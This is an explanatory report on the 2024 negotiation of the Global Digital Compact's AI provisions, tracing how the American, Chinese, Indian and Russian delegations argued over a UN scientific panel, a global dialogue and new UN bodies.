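# The US, Chinese, Indian and Russian envoys and the AI provisions of the Global Digital Compact

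## The Compact, its AI provisions and the four delegations

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) that United Nations (UN) member states adopted on 22 September 2024. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main outcome document of the UN Summit of the Future. The Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data governance and AI. In its AI chapter, member states committed to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. Two ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, co-facilitated the talks, chairing the meetings and writing the successive drafts.

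The four delegations came to the talks with different concerns. The American delegation warned against duplicating existing UN work, while the Chinese delegation wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The Indian delegation worried that too much regulation of digital technology in general would hold back innovation, and the Russian delegation opposed supranational regulators for AI.

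### How the text came about

The Compact grew out of several years of UN work on digital policy. A panel convened by the Secretary-General reported on "digital interdependence" in 2019, and a roadmap for digital cooperation followed in 2020. That same year, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states pledged to cooperate better on digital matters. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, as Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* recounts. (Digital Watch is an observatory of digital policy run by the non-profit foundation Diplo.)

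The UN held thematic sessions in 2023, and in December governments received a roadmap for the talks. Companies, academics and civil society groups also contributed. The process drew more than 550 submissions on behalf of over 6,000 entities, according to a letter of 16 April published by the United Nations (2024). Governments opened the 2024 consultations on 12 February, and the co-facilitators circulated an outline of the Compact on 23 February.

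The AI chapter of that outline was empty, so delegations had no wording on a panel or a dialogue to accept or reject. When they met to discuss the outline on 29 February, Eneström said the gap was temporary and reflected other UN discussions then under way, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, asked why the chapter was empty and insisted that talks on separate AI resolutions should not pre-empt the Compact. The General Assembly adopted the first such resolution on 21 March. All four delegations spoke at the February meeting. China and Russia addressed AI in general terms, while the United States and India kept to other digital matters.

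That wording dates from the zero draft, the first full text, which Milambo and Eneström (2024) sent to governments on 1 April and presented on 5 April. That day, Milambo told delegations that the Compact was a chance to lay foundations for international AI governance, which would have to complement what countries, regions and industry were already doing. The co-facilitators had planned to hold the first reading, at which delegations comment on the text section by section, on 12 April. It took place on 2 and 3 May, after the G77 and China asked for more time to consult capitals.

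A revised draft, Rev.1, followed on 15 May. Its cover letter (United Nations, 2024) says the draft draws on spoken and written comments from member states and observers. Delegations went through it on 6 and 7 June, according to the schedule reported by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, or IISD (2024). Eneström and Milambo planned to present Rev.2 on 20 June to the permanent representatives, the ambassadors who head each country's mission, and kept 3 July free for further talks. The published version of Rev.2, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), is dated 26 June.

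Through these months, delegations stated their positions aloud and in writing, and the co-facilitators, Eneström and Milambo, decided how to rewrite the text. The delegations did not amend it together line by line. A delegation's speech is therefore good evidence of what it wanted but much weaker evidence of what it obtained. The co-facilitators may have changed a phrase in response to one government or twenty, and they may have chosen words that nobody had proposed.

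In July the co-facilitators tried to close the talks with a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. The General Assembly had adopted the method during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). Governments received Rev.3 on 12 July and had until 3 p.m. on 16 July to object, and several did. Civil society groups complained in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that they had more trouble following this stage because the co-facilitators had published the earlier versions but not Rev.3.

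States renegotiated only the passages that had drawn objections, as Markovski and Knodel (2024) noted in an email exchange on a public mailing list. Governments were therefore still bargaining over particular wording at this late stage. Veni Markovski (2024), who follows UN affairs for the internet-naming body ICANN, gave 19 August as the date for the discussion of those passages. The co-facilitators issued Rev.4 on 28 August with a deadline the next afternoon, and states broke silence again, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), from the German domain registry DENIC. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* reports that delegations objected outside digital policy too, to 20 paragraphs of the Summit's draft declaration on future generations.

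The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states broke silence on the Compact before the Summit. On the Summit's opening day, Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact, and Belarus and North Korea were among the amendment's sponsors. The Assembly adopted the Pact that day with the Compact attached.

### What the AI chapter commits states to do

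Paragraph 4 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* limits the agreement's objectives, commitments and actions to "the non-military domain", a phrase the Compact does not define. Because this limit appears near the start, it applies to the whole agreement, including the panel and the dialogue. Nothing in the AI chapter commits a state to any rule about weapons or military AI.

The Compact's AI chapter is Objective 5. The numbering follows *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Paragraph 56(a) commits states to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN. The panel is to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing national, regional and international research. It must be multidisciplinary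 with balanced geographic representation, and the text gives it no power to regulate.

Under paragraph 56(b), states also commit to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN. Governments take part alongside "all relevant stakeholders", which in UN usage covers companies, engineers, academics and civil society. The dialogue is to meet in the margins of existing UN conferences and meetings rather than hold its own conference.

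Neither the panel nor the dialogue makes decisions on behalf of governments, and the adopted text does not specify where the decisions they are meant to inform will be made. Costa Rica's delegate had asked about this on 5 April, after welcoming both proposals.

The Compact does not specify how many experts sit on the panel, who chooses them, who pays for their work, how often the dialogue meets or whether it produces an agreed document. In paragraph 57, member states left these matters to a new negotiation. They asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two more co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, during the session that ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The co-facilitators were to work out the terms of reference for both bodies. The negotiation led to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment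 and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025.

Paragraphs 60 to 62 deal with capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. Paragraph 60 encourages international partnerships for training and for access to open AI models, open training data and computing power. In paragraph 61, states commit to using existing UN and other mechanisms to build high-performance computing skills in developing countries. Paragraph 62 promotes cooperation on representative data sets and affordable computing, both between richer and poorer countries and among developing countries.

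In paragraph 63, on funding, member states stress the need for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and ask the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. He was to take into account the Global Fund on AI recommended by his High-level Advisory Body on AI, and to report back within the same session of the Assembly. The paragraph does not create a fund or require any government to contribute to one.

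In these paragraphs, states "commit" to the panel and the dialogue but only "encourage" the partnerships and "request" ideas about funding from someone else. The adopted text therefore promised less on computing power and training, which a developing country might care about most, than on new institutions. Paragraph 64 adds the general qualification that states will carry out the Compact while respecting national policies, priorities and legal frameworks. Paragraph 74 schedules a high-level review for the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

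### The envoys and their instructions

A permanent representative, called an envoy here, speaks for the government in UN meetings, directs the mission's negotiators and reports to the capital. Envoys follow instructions on policy. At the 5 April meeting, for example, India's delegate offered only preliminary views because officials in the capital were still analysing the text, and Singapore's ambassador made the same point for a group of small states, according to the transcript published as Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). An envoy can advise the capital, choose the tone of a speech and judge when to press a point, but cannot accept a text that the government has decided to reject. The statements are therefore best read as government positions, whoever delivered them.

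Linda Thomas-Greenfield led the US mission from February 2021 to January 2025, a period that included all of the talks. She was a career diplomat and former assistant secretary of state for African affairs.

Fu Cong succeeded Zhang Jun as China's envoy in spring 2024. He had headed China's mission to the European Union and, before that, the foreign ministry's arms control department. He was not yet envoy when China's delegation spoke on 29 February.

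Ruchira Kamboj, a career diplomat, was India's envoy from August 2022 until she retired at the start of June 2024. Her successor, Parvathaneni Harish, arrived from the embassy in Berlin in September. In between, a deputy ran the mission as chargé d'affaires, or acting head. India had no permanent representative in New York when the co-facilitators issued Rev.2, Rev.3 and Rev.4, the drafts at the center of the final negotiations.

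Vassily Nebenzia has represented Russia since July 2017. He was a deputy foreign minister before that.

None of the four envoys could attend every meeting. A sizeable mission has several ambassadors and a staff of specialists, and the specialists usually follow a negotiation like this one day to day. The envoys of the United States, China and Russia also sit on the Security Council, which can take up much of their time. At summits, leaders and ministers speak instead of the envoys. At the Summit of the Future, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke for India, Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Vershinin for Russia. Countries also speak through groups. India and China both aligned themselves with Uganda's statements for the G77 and China on 29 February and 5 April, and in October 2024 Pakistan spoke on the Pact for a like-minded group of 16 states that included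 China and Russia.

The table shows who spoke at the two spring meetings, as far as the transcripts identify them.

| Country | 29 February 2024 | 5 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Delegate, not named | "Ambassador Chris" |
| China | Delegate, not named | Delegate, not named |
| India | Delegate, not named | Delegate, not named |
| Russia | Delegate, not named | Did not speak |

The way Eneström addressed the speakers helps narrow down who some of them were. On 5 April she addressed several ambassadors by first name, so "Ambassador Chris" was probably Christopher Lu, who then represented the United States on UN management and reform, and was certainly not Thomas-Greenfield. She thanked India's representative for "his" statement, which rules out Kamboj. She called the Romanian and EU speakers permanent representatives but the Chinese speaker only the representative of China, which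 suggests, but does not prove, that a colleague of Fu's delivered the remarks.

Russia's absence on 5 April has limited significance. The discussion had no advance list of speakers. Delegations pressed a button to ask for the floor, and Eneström closed the discussion when nobody else did. Russia, like every other state, could also submit written comments until 18 April.

### Machine-made transcripts

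The Digital Watch pages on these meetings need careful handling because an AI system produced them from recordings, and each carries a warning that its accuracy cannot be guaranteed. The pages for 29 February and 5 April include a transcript as well as summaries. The page on the opening consultation, *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024), has reports of what each country said, which can contain serious errors. One report splits Chola Milambo into two ambassadors, "Chula and Milambo", and another has Uganda speaking for the G7, a group of rich democracies, when it spoke for the G77.

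The transcripts are more reliable but still contain errors. The one for 5 April quotes China's delegate as looking forward to the final report of "each lab", a mishearing of HLAB, the abbreviation for the High-level Advisory Body on AI. A more serious error is in the statement for the G77 and China, where the transcript says new UN bodies "should already be discussed" if they fill existing gaps. The speaker almost certainly said "only", not "already". This error turns a condition into an endorsement. India and China had both just aligned themselves with the group on this point.

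Some of the English is also an interpreter's and not the speaker's, and Milambo said on 29 February that the interpreters were struggling to keep up. National statements that day had an automatic three-minute limit, and several transcripts break off mid-sentence. The UN's video of the meeting is the authority for a delegation's exact words.

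## The United States and China on the UN's role in AI

In 2024 the United States and China each introduced a resolution on AI in the General Assembly, and each supported the other's. Both governments wanted the UN to help developing countries use the technology, but they disagreed about how large a role the UN should have in governing it. American diplomats argued that existing UN agencies and forums outside the UN could handle most of the governance. Chinese diplomats wanted the UN to lead because every country has a seat there.

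### The American resolution

Linda Thomas-Greenfield presented the American draft to reporters outside the Security Council on 14 March 2024, speaking for the United States and 54 co-sponsors, including India. China became a co-sponsor later. According to her remarks in the United Nations' *Linda Thomas-Greenfield (USA) on the resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she wanted AI to benefit countries at every level of development, and she named health, food security, energy and education among its uses.

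She made a fuller case on 21 March, when she introduced the resolution to the Assembly. She said deepfakes could undercut political debate in a year when more than half the world's population would elect leaders, and that biased algorithms could worsen discrimination. But she said AI could also help diagnose disease earlier, predict floods better and monitor farm soil more closely. American negotiators had consulted more than 120 countries, and PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution* reports that these included Russia, China and Cuba.

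The resolution's sponsors asked governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, partly through domestic regulation, and to respect human rights when using it. They also urged states to help developing countries gain fair access to AI and improve digital literacy, UN News (2024) reported. GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* quotes the firmest wording, a call to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. Like the Compact, the resolution covers only non-military AI.

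*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an analysis in the American Journal of International Law, notes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no treaty negotiation and proposes no form of international AI governance.

Thomas-Greenfield told the General Assembly that the United States had designed its resolution to amplify the work of existing UN entities, and she named ITU, UNESCO and the Human Rights Council (UN General Assembly, *63rd plenary meeting*, 2024). Vice President Kamala Harris made a broader case for common norms. In *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024), she wrote that a technology with global impact needs global action and that a common set of understandings should guide all nations. The United States thus argued for worldwide principles that existing organizations would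 apply in their own fields.

Thomas-Greenfield mentioned the Compact once in her speech of 21 March, saying that the United States intended the resolution to complement future UN initiatives, including the Compact negotiations and the work of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. She spoke eleven days before the co-facilitators issued the zero draft, when the Compact's AI chapter was still empty. Her remark shows that she welcomed the negotiations, but not what she thought of the scientific panel or the global dialogue. Christopher Lu and his colleagues made the American case on new institutions.

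### American objections to new UN bodies

The United States accepted early on that the Compact would deal with AI. In its written submission on the Compact's contents, the US government recommended building on the 2022 work of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting of governments, companies and civil society whose themes that year included AI. It also argued that some other issues belonged to established processes and fell outside the Compact's scope. On 29 February 2024 the American delegation opposed creating a Digital Cooperation Forum, a new UN meeting to review how states carried out the Compact, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024).

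On 5 April, after the co-facilitators presented the zero draft, the American speaker said that UN proposals on AI governance should rest on "rigorous analysis", fit the mandates of UN entities and not duplicate existing work. The speaker wanted delegations to look first at how to support existing UN bodies, and wanted existing UN processes to handle the Compact's follow-up. But the delegation was open to exploring a new UN service that would advise on human rights in digital matters.

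The speaker was almost certainly Lu. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article by Lynch (2024) for the development news outlet Devex, names him as the official overseeing the American negotiations on the Compact. It also quotes him on the work of ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme in words nearly identical to those in the transcript of 5 April.

The United States went further in a confidential paper, seen by Lynch, that it circulated to other governments in response to proposals from the High-level Advisory Body. At a briefing on 25 March, the advisory body had suggested a scientific panel reporting every six months, an annual high-level meeting on AI governance, a small AI office in the UN secretariat and a global fund starting with $10 billion. The zero draft included a panel and a fund, but set the fund's target at $100 million.

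American officials wrote that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". They argued that governments first had to understand and agree where existing agencies fell short. In the meantime, the Food and Agriculture Organization could examine AI's uses in food security, and the World Meteorological Organization its uses in weather forecasting. The officials said a UN forum for debating AI governance might overlap with the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development dating from 2003. They also said a scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions and so do more harm than good.

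The officials also told other governments not to read the March resolution as a call for new agencies. They recognized a unique role for the UN in building consensus but did not accept that it should be at the center of international work on AI. They said companies, scientists and civil society all needed to take part in that work, and some of it could happen outside the UN. Lu was more guarded in public, telling Lynch that the United States was "actively reviewing" the AI proposals to make sure they strengthened existing bodies.

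By 7 October, two weeks after the Summit of the Future, the United States had narrowed its public objection. Lu told the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) that the United States was proud to have supported the Compact, but he cautioned against duplication on AI. He said that nothing in the Compact mandated a new UN office on AI and that the United States did not support one. In the speech he did not object to the panel or the dialogue, although the confidential paper had called new panels premature less than six months earlier. The speech is a partial statement of the American position, because Lu said he would mention only a few of the clarifications in a detailed list the delegation had submitted in writing.

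Several features of the final agreement help explain how Washington could support it while still resisting new UN machinery. Lu stressed that the Pact and its annexes did not create or change any obligation under international law, so joining consensus did not change American law or policy. Outside its AI chapter, the Compact also contained much that the delegation had asked for, including commitments on human rights and a role for companies and civil society in internet governance. On AI, states agreed to much less than the advisory body had proposed in March and left the detailed terms for later. Lu did not explain why the United States accepted a panel after all, so compromise is a likely but undocumented explanation.

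His point about an office was narrower than it may sound. The co-facilitators' zero draft proposed an office to coordinate UN work on digital and emerging technologies in general. The General Assembly established such an office, UN ODET, on 1 January 2025, and its work includes AI governance.

### China's case for the UN as the main channel

On 29 February, China's speaker began with the unequal spread of the technology, citing the 2.7 billion people without internet access, and asked for infrastructure, finance and training for developing countries. According to Digital Watch's machine-generated report of that United Nations meeting, China also wanted the UN to have a key role in AI governance and called for wide consultation that included developing countries. The delegation opposed using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs.

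On 5 April, China's delegate said the UN "should be the main channel for global AI governance", which is the best-known wording of the position. He said developing countries needed full and equal access to AI technologies, more representation in governing them and help building capacity. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he also asked the UN to make full use of existing mechanisms and avoid duplication, much as the American speaker had done minutes earlier.

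The same delegate wanted the Compact's follow-up and review to be driven by member states and based on consensus. In the transcript, he says this after he has finished discussing AI. Lynch's article places this demand next to his remarks on AI, so the two read as a single proposal for governing AI. China may well have wanted consensus among states on AI too, but the delegate did not say so on 5 April.

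Much of this vocabulary came with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. The initiative supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. On 29 February the Chinese delegation offered the initiative as a model for international discussion and a possible basis for future rules. It gave Chinese diplomats a position before the Compact had any wording on AI. Its effect on that wording is hard to show, because many governments wanted a larger role for developing countries, and the co-facilitators told delegations on 5 April that they had tried to limit references to existing initiatives.

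Fu Cong made the argument most sharply on 7 October, when he opened the Assembly debate in which Lu also spoke. Without naming any country, he said it did not serve humankind's common interests for a "small circle" or small bloc to monopolize the governance of emerging technologies. He wanted the UN to keep a leading role in AI governance, develop rules that all countries recognized and set up a mechanism in which all could take part and benefit equally. Fu spoke in Chinese, so the Assembly's record gives a translation. His mission published its own English version the same day as *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2024).

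This case is strong because AI affects countries that have no say in the smaller groups now writing principles for it. Governments outside a group of seven rich democracies had no chance to change its rules, however good those rules may be. The argument does not depend on trusting China. The High-level Advisory Body told member states in March that no other institution matched the UN's inclusiveness and legitimacy, and the G77 and China asked for the UN to have a leading role. Fu's call for a mechanism went further than the delegation's remarks in April, but he did not describe how it would work or what powers it would have.

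### The two resolutions compared

China's resolution followed in July 2024. It dealt with international cooperation to build AI capacity in developing countries, a subject the American text had covered more briefly.

| | American resolution (78/265) | Chinese resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | July 2024, without a vote |
| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that speeds up sustainable development | Cooperation on AI capacity-building in developing countries |
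| Sponsors | United States, with more than 120 states co-sponsoring | China, with a core group of states |
| Position of the other government | China co-sponsored | United States supported |

News reports slightly overstated the agreement reached in March. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, after its President asked whether members wished to adopt the text and no one objected. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) describes a unanimous vote. Mexico's delegate then tried to explain her country's position, but the President refused because he had already closed the item. GZERO Media counts Russia among the resolution's supporters, but Russia was neither among the co-sponsors for whom Thomas-Greenfield spoke on 14 March nor among the additional sponsors announced on 21 March.

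Mutual support was still unusual for two rivals, and it reflected real common ground. Both governments wanted poorer countries to have the skills and equipment to use AI, and both were content to record that in non-binding texts. Neither had to give way on the UN's role to support the American resolution, because the Americans had left institutions out of it. Thomas-Greenfield called it "just the first step", according to DW, but the two governments had different next steps in mind.

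China Daily reports that China followed its resolution with an action plan on AI capacity-building and, with Zambia, a Group of Friends, the UN's name for an informal coalition of states. Fu later said the purpose was to carry out both the resolution and the Compact, so that the benefits of digital change would reach every country. A government that lacks engineers and computing power gains little from a seat in a discussion about AI. China's program was meant to address that problem, so Fu was defending more than the principle of equal representation.

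### Whether avoiding duplication protects the leading AI power

One could object that the American position preserves arrangements in which the United States is already strong. In her speech of 21 March, Thomas-Greenfield said the resolution built on international efforts including the G7's Hiroshima process, the AI principles of the G20 and of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 states and the European Union had endorsed. None of the groups behind these efforts is open to all UN members. If the UN creates nothing new, governments will still discuss AI most closely in these groups, which is roughly what Fu meant by a small circle.

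Some small countries did see a gap. According to Digital Watch's summary of the February meeting, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic said there was no multilateral framework for deciding whether and how to develop advanced technologies, or how to share their benefits. The American examples do not fully address this gap. An agriculture agency can study AI in farming and a weather agency can study it in forecasting, but neither has reason to assess the risks of a general-purpose system. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics comes closer, but it does not provide the regular scientific assessment that the advisory body wanted from a panel.

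But the worry about duplication was widely shared, and many who voiced it had no leading AI industry to protect. On 5 April the G77 and China made its support for new bodies conditional on gaps in existing arrangements and pointed to the UN's shortage of money. China itself had also asked the UN to avoid duplication. Japan wanted to match the Compact's commitments to existing institutions before anyone considered new ones. Switzerland warned that extra bodies would make the system less inclusive for small countries, which cannot staff them all, and asked for a detailed analysis of the gaps. In October the EU and the UK were still urging delegations to fit UN work around what others were doing.

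The American delegation placed the burden of proof differently from the G77 and China, which wanted the UN to lead and would accept new bodies that filled a gap. In its confidential April paper, the United States called all proposals for such bodies premature and left open whether the UN should lead at all. It also complained that a scientific panel might not reach consensus, which had little to do with duplication, since a panel can report disagreement among experts and still be useful. The objection is therefore strong against the April paper but much weaker against Lu's speech in October. By then the United States had joined consensus on both the panel and the dialogue and was publicly refusing only an office.

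### Whether UN leadership favours state control

China's critics were worried about who would be in the room. Only governments vote in the General Assembly. Western governments generally prefer what UN diplomats call a multi-stakeholder model, in which people outside government also help to make the rules. Lynch quotes a coalition of civil society groups that accused authoritarian states, China among them, of using the Compact to promote "a state-controlled digital world". Anda Bologa argued after the Summit, in CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, that Russia and China had gained ground simply because the Compact acknowledged the Assembly's role in digital governance. (CEPA is the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank.)

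China's conduct at home gives the concern some weight. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. Less than a year later, China co-sponsored the American resolution, which calls for an end to the use of AI that cannot comply with human rights law. China could do both because the resolution is non-binding. The demand for consensus in the Compact's follow-up also matters, because requiring every government's agreement lets any of them block a criticism or recommendation it dislikes.

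The adopted Compact gives little support to the most alarming version of this argument. It lets companies and civil society take part in the global dialogue, and it gives the scientific panel no power to regulate. Bologa herself counted the inclusion of human rights law as a victory for the Western approach. Some governments that are not authoritarian also wanted the UN to lead. Kenya asked for this in February, and Armenia welcomed the zero draft's recognition of a central UN role.

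The critics also drew heavily on the history of the internet. Engineers, companies and civil society help to run it through their own institutions, which a UN process could push aside. AI had no such institutions in 2024. Companies built the systems and governments regulated them country by country, so a UN dialogue had less to displace.

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council think tank raised a more specific concern with Lynch in April. He praised the zero draft's many references to human rights but saw in it an attempt to concentrate governance functions in the Secretary-General's office. That criticism applies as much to a powerful UN secretariat as to powerful governments. It is closer to Lu's objection to an AI office than to anything China's delegation had proposed in the spring.

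## India and Russia on sovereignty and new UN bodies

The Indian and Russian governments both invoked national sovereignty in 2024, and both asked the UN to build on its existing institutions. India nevertheless joined the consensus on the Compact. Russia did not stop the Assembly from adopting the text but dissociated itself from it. Indian diplomats mainly wanted each country to keep control of its own data and digital systems, while Russian diplomats mainly wanted governments to keep the power to make decisions at the UN.

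### India's response to the AI proposals

On 29 February, when the Compact's AI chapter was still empty, India asked the co-facilitators to build on existing bodies. It named ITU and the Internet Governance Forum, according to Digital Watch's summary. Governments make ITU's decisions, while the Forum includes non-governmental participants and makes no decisions. By supporting both, India avoided taking sides between governments that wanted a state-led UN process and those that preferred a multi-stakeholder one.

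The Indian delegation's only known comment on the panel came on 5 April, when its speaker said India "takes note" of the scientific panel, a mechanism for coordinating UN work and a funding mechanism. He added neither praise nor criticism and did not mention the global dialogue. In UN usage, "takes note" signals neither approval nor disapproval, and other delegations used the phrase that morning for different purposes. Indonesia, speaking for the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, took note of the follow-up proposals and promised to study them. The EU took note of the draft's ambition and then criticized the number of new entities it would create.

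His remark was probably a way to delay taking a position, since India did take part in the new institutions. The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* reports that a junior minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, led India's delegation to the first global dialogue in July 2026.

The speaker was firmer about data, saying that the draft's section on data flows and data governance did not adequately account for data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the data its people and institutions produce. In Digital Watch's transcript he refers to "internal" data governance, but the section was about international data governance. He also wanted more discussion of how to set standards for data, and stronger commitments from companies to protect users, especially children.

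There is a good case for putting data first, because developers train AI systems on data, and a government that cannot set rules for data collected on its territory will have trouble enforcing its privacy laws or helping local firms compete. A seat on a UN panel would not solve that problem. But strict national control can make it harder for companies in smaller countries to trade and use foreign services. The G77 and China, whose statement India supported that day, wanted more cooperation to let data cross borders. India's speaker did not explain how he would reconcile the two aims, and did not connect data sovereignty to AI.

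### Kamboj, Harish and digital public infrastructure

India's envoys focused on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and similar functions that public and private services run on. On 25 April, a week before delegations met on 2 May to review the zero draft, Ruchira Kamboj's mission hosted a conference at UN headquarters on the Citizen Stack, India's collection of such systems.

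In *First Conference on India's Citizen Stack*, Kamboj (2024) described Geeta, a tailor in the small town of Khurja who used to travel to a city bank every month to deposit her earnings. Geeta now takes payments on her phone through UPI, India's instant payment system, and has customers across the country. Kamboj said India had reached 80 percent financial inclusion within six years, progress that would otherwise have taken decades. She invited other countries to work with India but did not mention AI or the Compact.

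Other speakers gave details of the offer, the Indian news agency IANS reports in *India exemplifies how digital revolution can become accessible to millions* (2024). Electronics Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India had set up a global repository of more than 55 systems from 16 countries after hosting the G20 summit in 2023. India had also pledged $200 million to a fund that would help developing countries adopt them. Amitabh Kant, India's chief negotiator at that summit, advised other governments to adapt the Indian model to their own needs rather than copy it. The mission arranged individual sessions the next day for countries that wanted to try the model.

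Parvathaneni Harish (listed in the official record as "Mr. Parvathaneni"), who had succeeded Kamboj, returned to the subject in the Assembly on 7 October. He said India supports global digital governance that upholds national sovereignty and integrity, and he wanted an open and inclusive process to produce a comprehensive framework for digital public infrastructure. He was pleased that the Compact attempted to address this. According to the UN General Assembly's record, his main disappointment was that the Pact did not go far enough on enlarging the Security Council. India wanted more permanent and non-permanent seats, and negotiations with a deadline.

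Harish did not mention AI, the scientific panel or the global dialogue in that speech. Neither he nor Kamboj is known to have publicly discussed the Compact's AI provisions in 2024. The best evidence of India's position remains the 5 April remark by a colleague who is not named in the transcript.

Indian officials did not explain why they said so little about the AI bodies, but their reasons for promoting digital public infrastructure are fairly clear. India had working systems that other governments could inspect and adopt, while the panel and the dialogue were still proposals with no settled membership or budget. Promoting these systems also set India apart from its rivals. IANS contrasts India's open infrastructure, which public and private organizations can both use, with commercial systems in the West and government-controlled ones in China. The infrastructure also suited a government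 concerned about sovereignty, because each country could run its own version without giving authority to a new UN body.

India's model links identity to payments and public services, so it can expose a lot of personal information if it fails or a government misuses it. On 5 April the American speaker asked that such infrastructure prioritise safeguards, and Australia's speaker warned about data quality and security. India's delegate welcomed work on safeguards. Digital payments also do little to help a government judge whether an imported AI system is safe, which is closer to the scientific panel's purpose. India could reasonably pursue both digital infrastructure and the panel's work, and it kept that option open by joining the consensus.

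### Russia's objections before the Summit

On 29 February, the Russian delegation disagreed that there was an urgent need for supranational AI regulators, meaning bodies with authority over governments. According to Digital Watch's summary, it also asked that day for technology, training and funding for developing countries, for rules to hold digital companies accountable and prevent monopolies, and for online platforms to take more responsibility for harmful content. It wanted to keep international information security out of the Compact.

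The case against a supranational regulator does not depend on who makes it. Such a body would make decisions for people who could not vote it out. The countries with the strongest AI industries would supply much of its expertise and might write rules that suited their own companies. It was also reasonable to doubt that one was urgently needed, since in February 2024 states had not agreed on what existing institutions were failing to do.

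But the co-facilitators had not yet proposed any AI body when the delegation spoke. Neither the panel nor the dialogue became a regulator, so the final text met Russia's demand on this point, though the Russian objection may or may not have contributed to that outcome.

### The amendment and the vote

When the Summit opened on 22 September, Russia's Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Vershinin told the Assembly that it technically had nothing to adopt, because delegations had not agreed on the text. He asked the Assembly's President, Philemon Yang, to postpone the decision. Vershinin said that if Yang went ahead, Russia would propose an amendment to the Pact and its annexes, based on the principle that the UN should not interfere in the domestic affairs of states. In *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection*, the Russian state news agency TASS quotes him as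 presenting the amendment on behalf of Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia. North Korea was also a sponsor, and Venezuela's delegate later said his delegation had submitted it too.

The UN Charter already bars the organization from intervening in essentially domestic matters, so Russia could present its amendment as restating a rule that every member had accepted. But accepting the amendment would have reopened a text in which many governments had made concessions. Israel's delegate said on 7 October that his country could equally have insisted on detailed language about terrorism.

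The Assembly voted on a motion to set the amendment aside, not on the amendment itself. The motion passed with 143 in favour, 15 abstaining and 7 against: Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran. Yang then declared the Pact adopted by consensus, with the Compact attached. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, gives the same figures but wrongly treats the 143 votes as votes for the Pact, which was never put to a vote.

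Russia's complaint about procedure was stronger than this result suggests. The Assembly's resolution on arrangements for the Summit required states to agree on the Pact and its annexes by consensus in advance, and delegations had objected to successive drafts until shortly before it opened. Speaking for Russia on 7 October, Dmitry Chumakov said the working methods let delegations state their positions to the coordinators but not negotiate the text with one another, which is broadly how the talks on the Compact worked.

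South Africa's delegate remembered the talks differently, calling them intensive and transparent and saying everyone had had a chance to express a view. Russia's reading of the consensus rule would also let a handful of governments hold up a text that nearly all the others accept. Vershinin said Russia had pursued the priorities of the "global majority" as well as its own, but the 143 votes could not all have come from Western states.

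### Which objections concerned AI

On 22 September, Vershinin announced that Russia was dissociating itself from the Pact and the Compact. He gave the reasons in Russia's national statement to the Summit, which Chumakov dated to 23 September. In *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*, he complained that the Compact helped those who wanted to put non-governmental bodies on an equal footing with governments in decisions on technology, and that it created additional review mechanisms with unclear mandates. He did not mention AI, the panel or the dialogue.

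Most of his statement concerned other matters. He objected to faster nuclear disarmament and to a stronger role for the UN human rights office, which he accused of bias towards Western interests. He also complained that the Pact quoted principles of international law selectively and left out non-interference.

Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) identifies Chumakov as Russia's deputy permanent representative. On 7 October he repeated the complaint about non-governmental bodies but not the one about review mechanisms. He added that the Pact prejudged a debate on funding for the human rights office and rewrote earlier agreements on how development relates to human rights.

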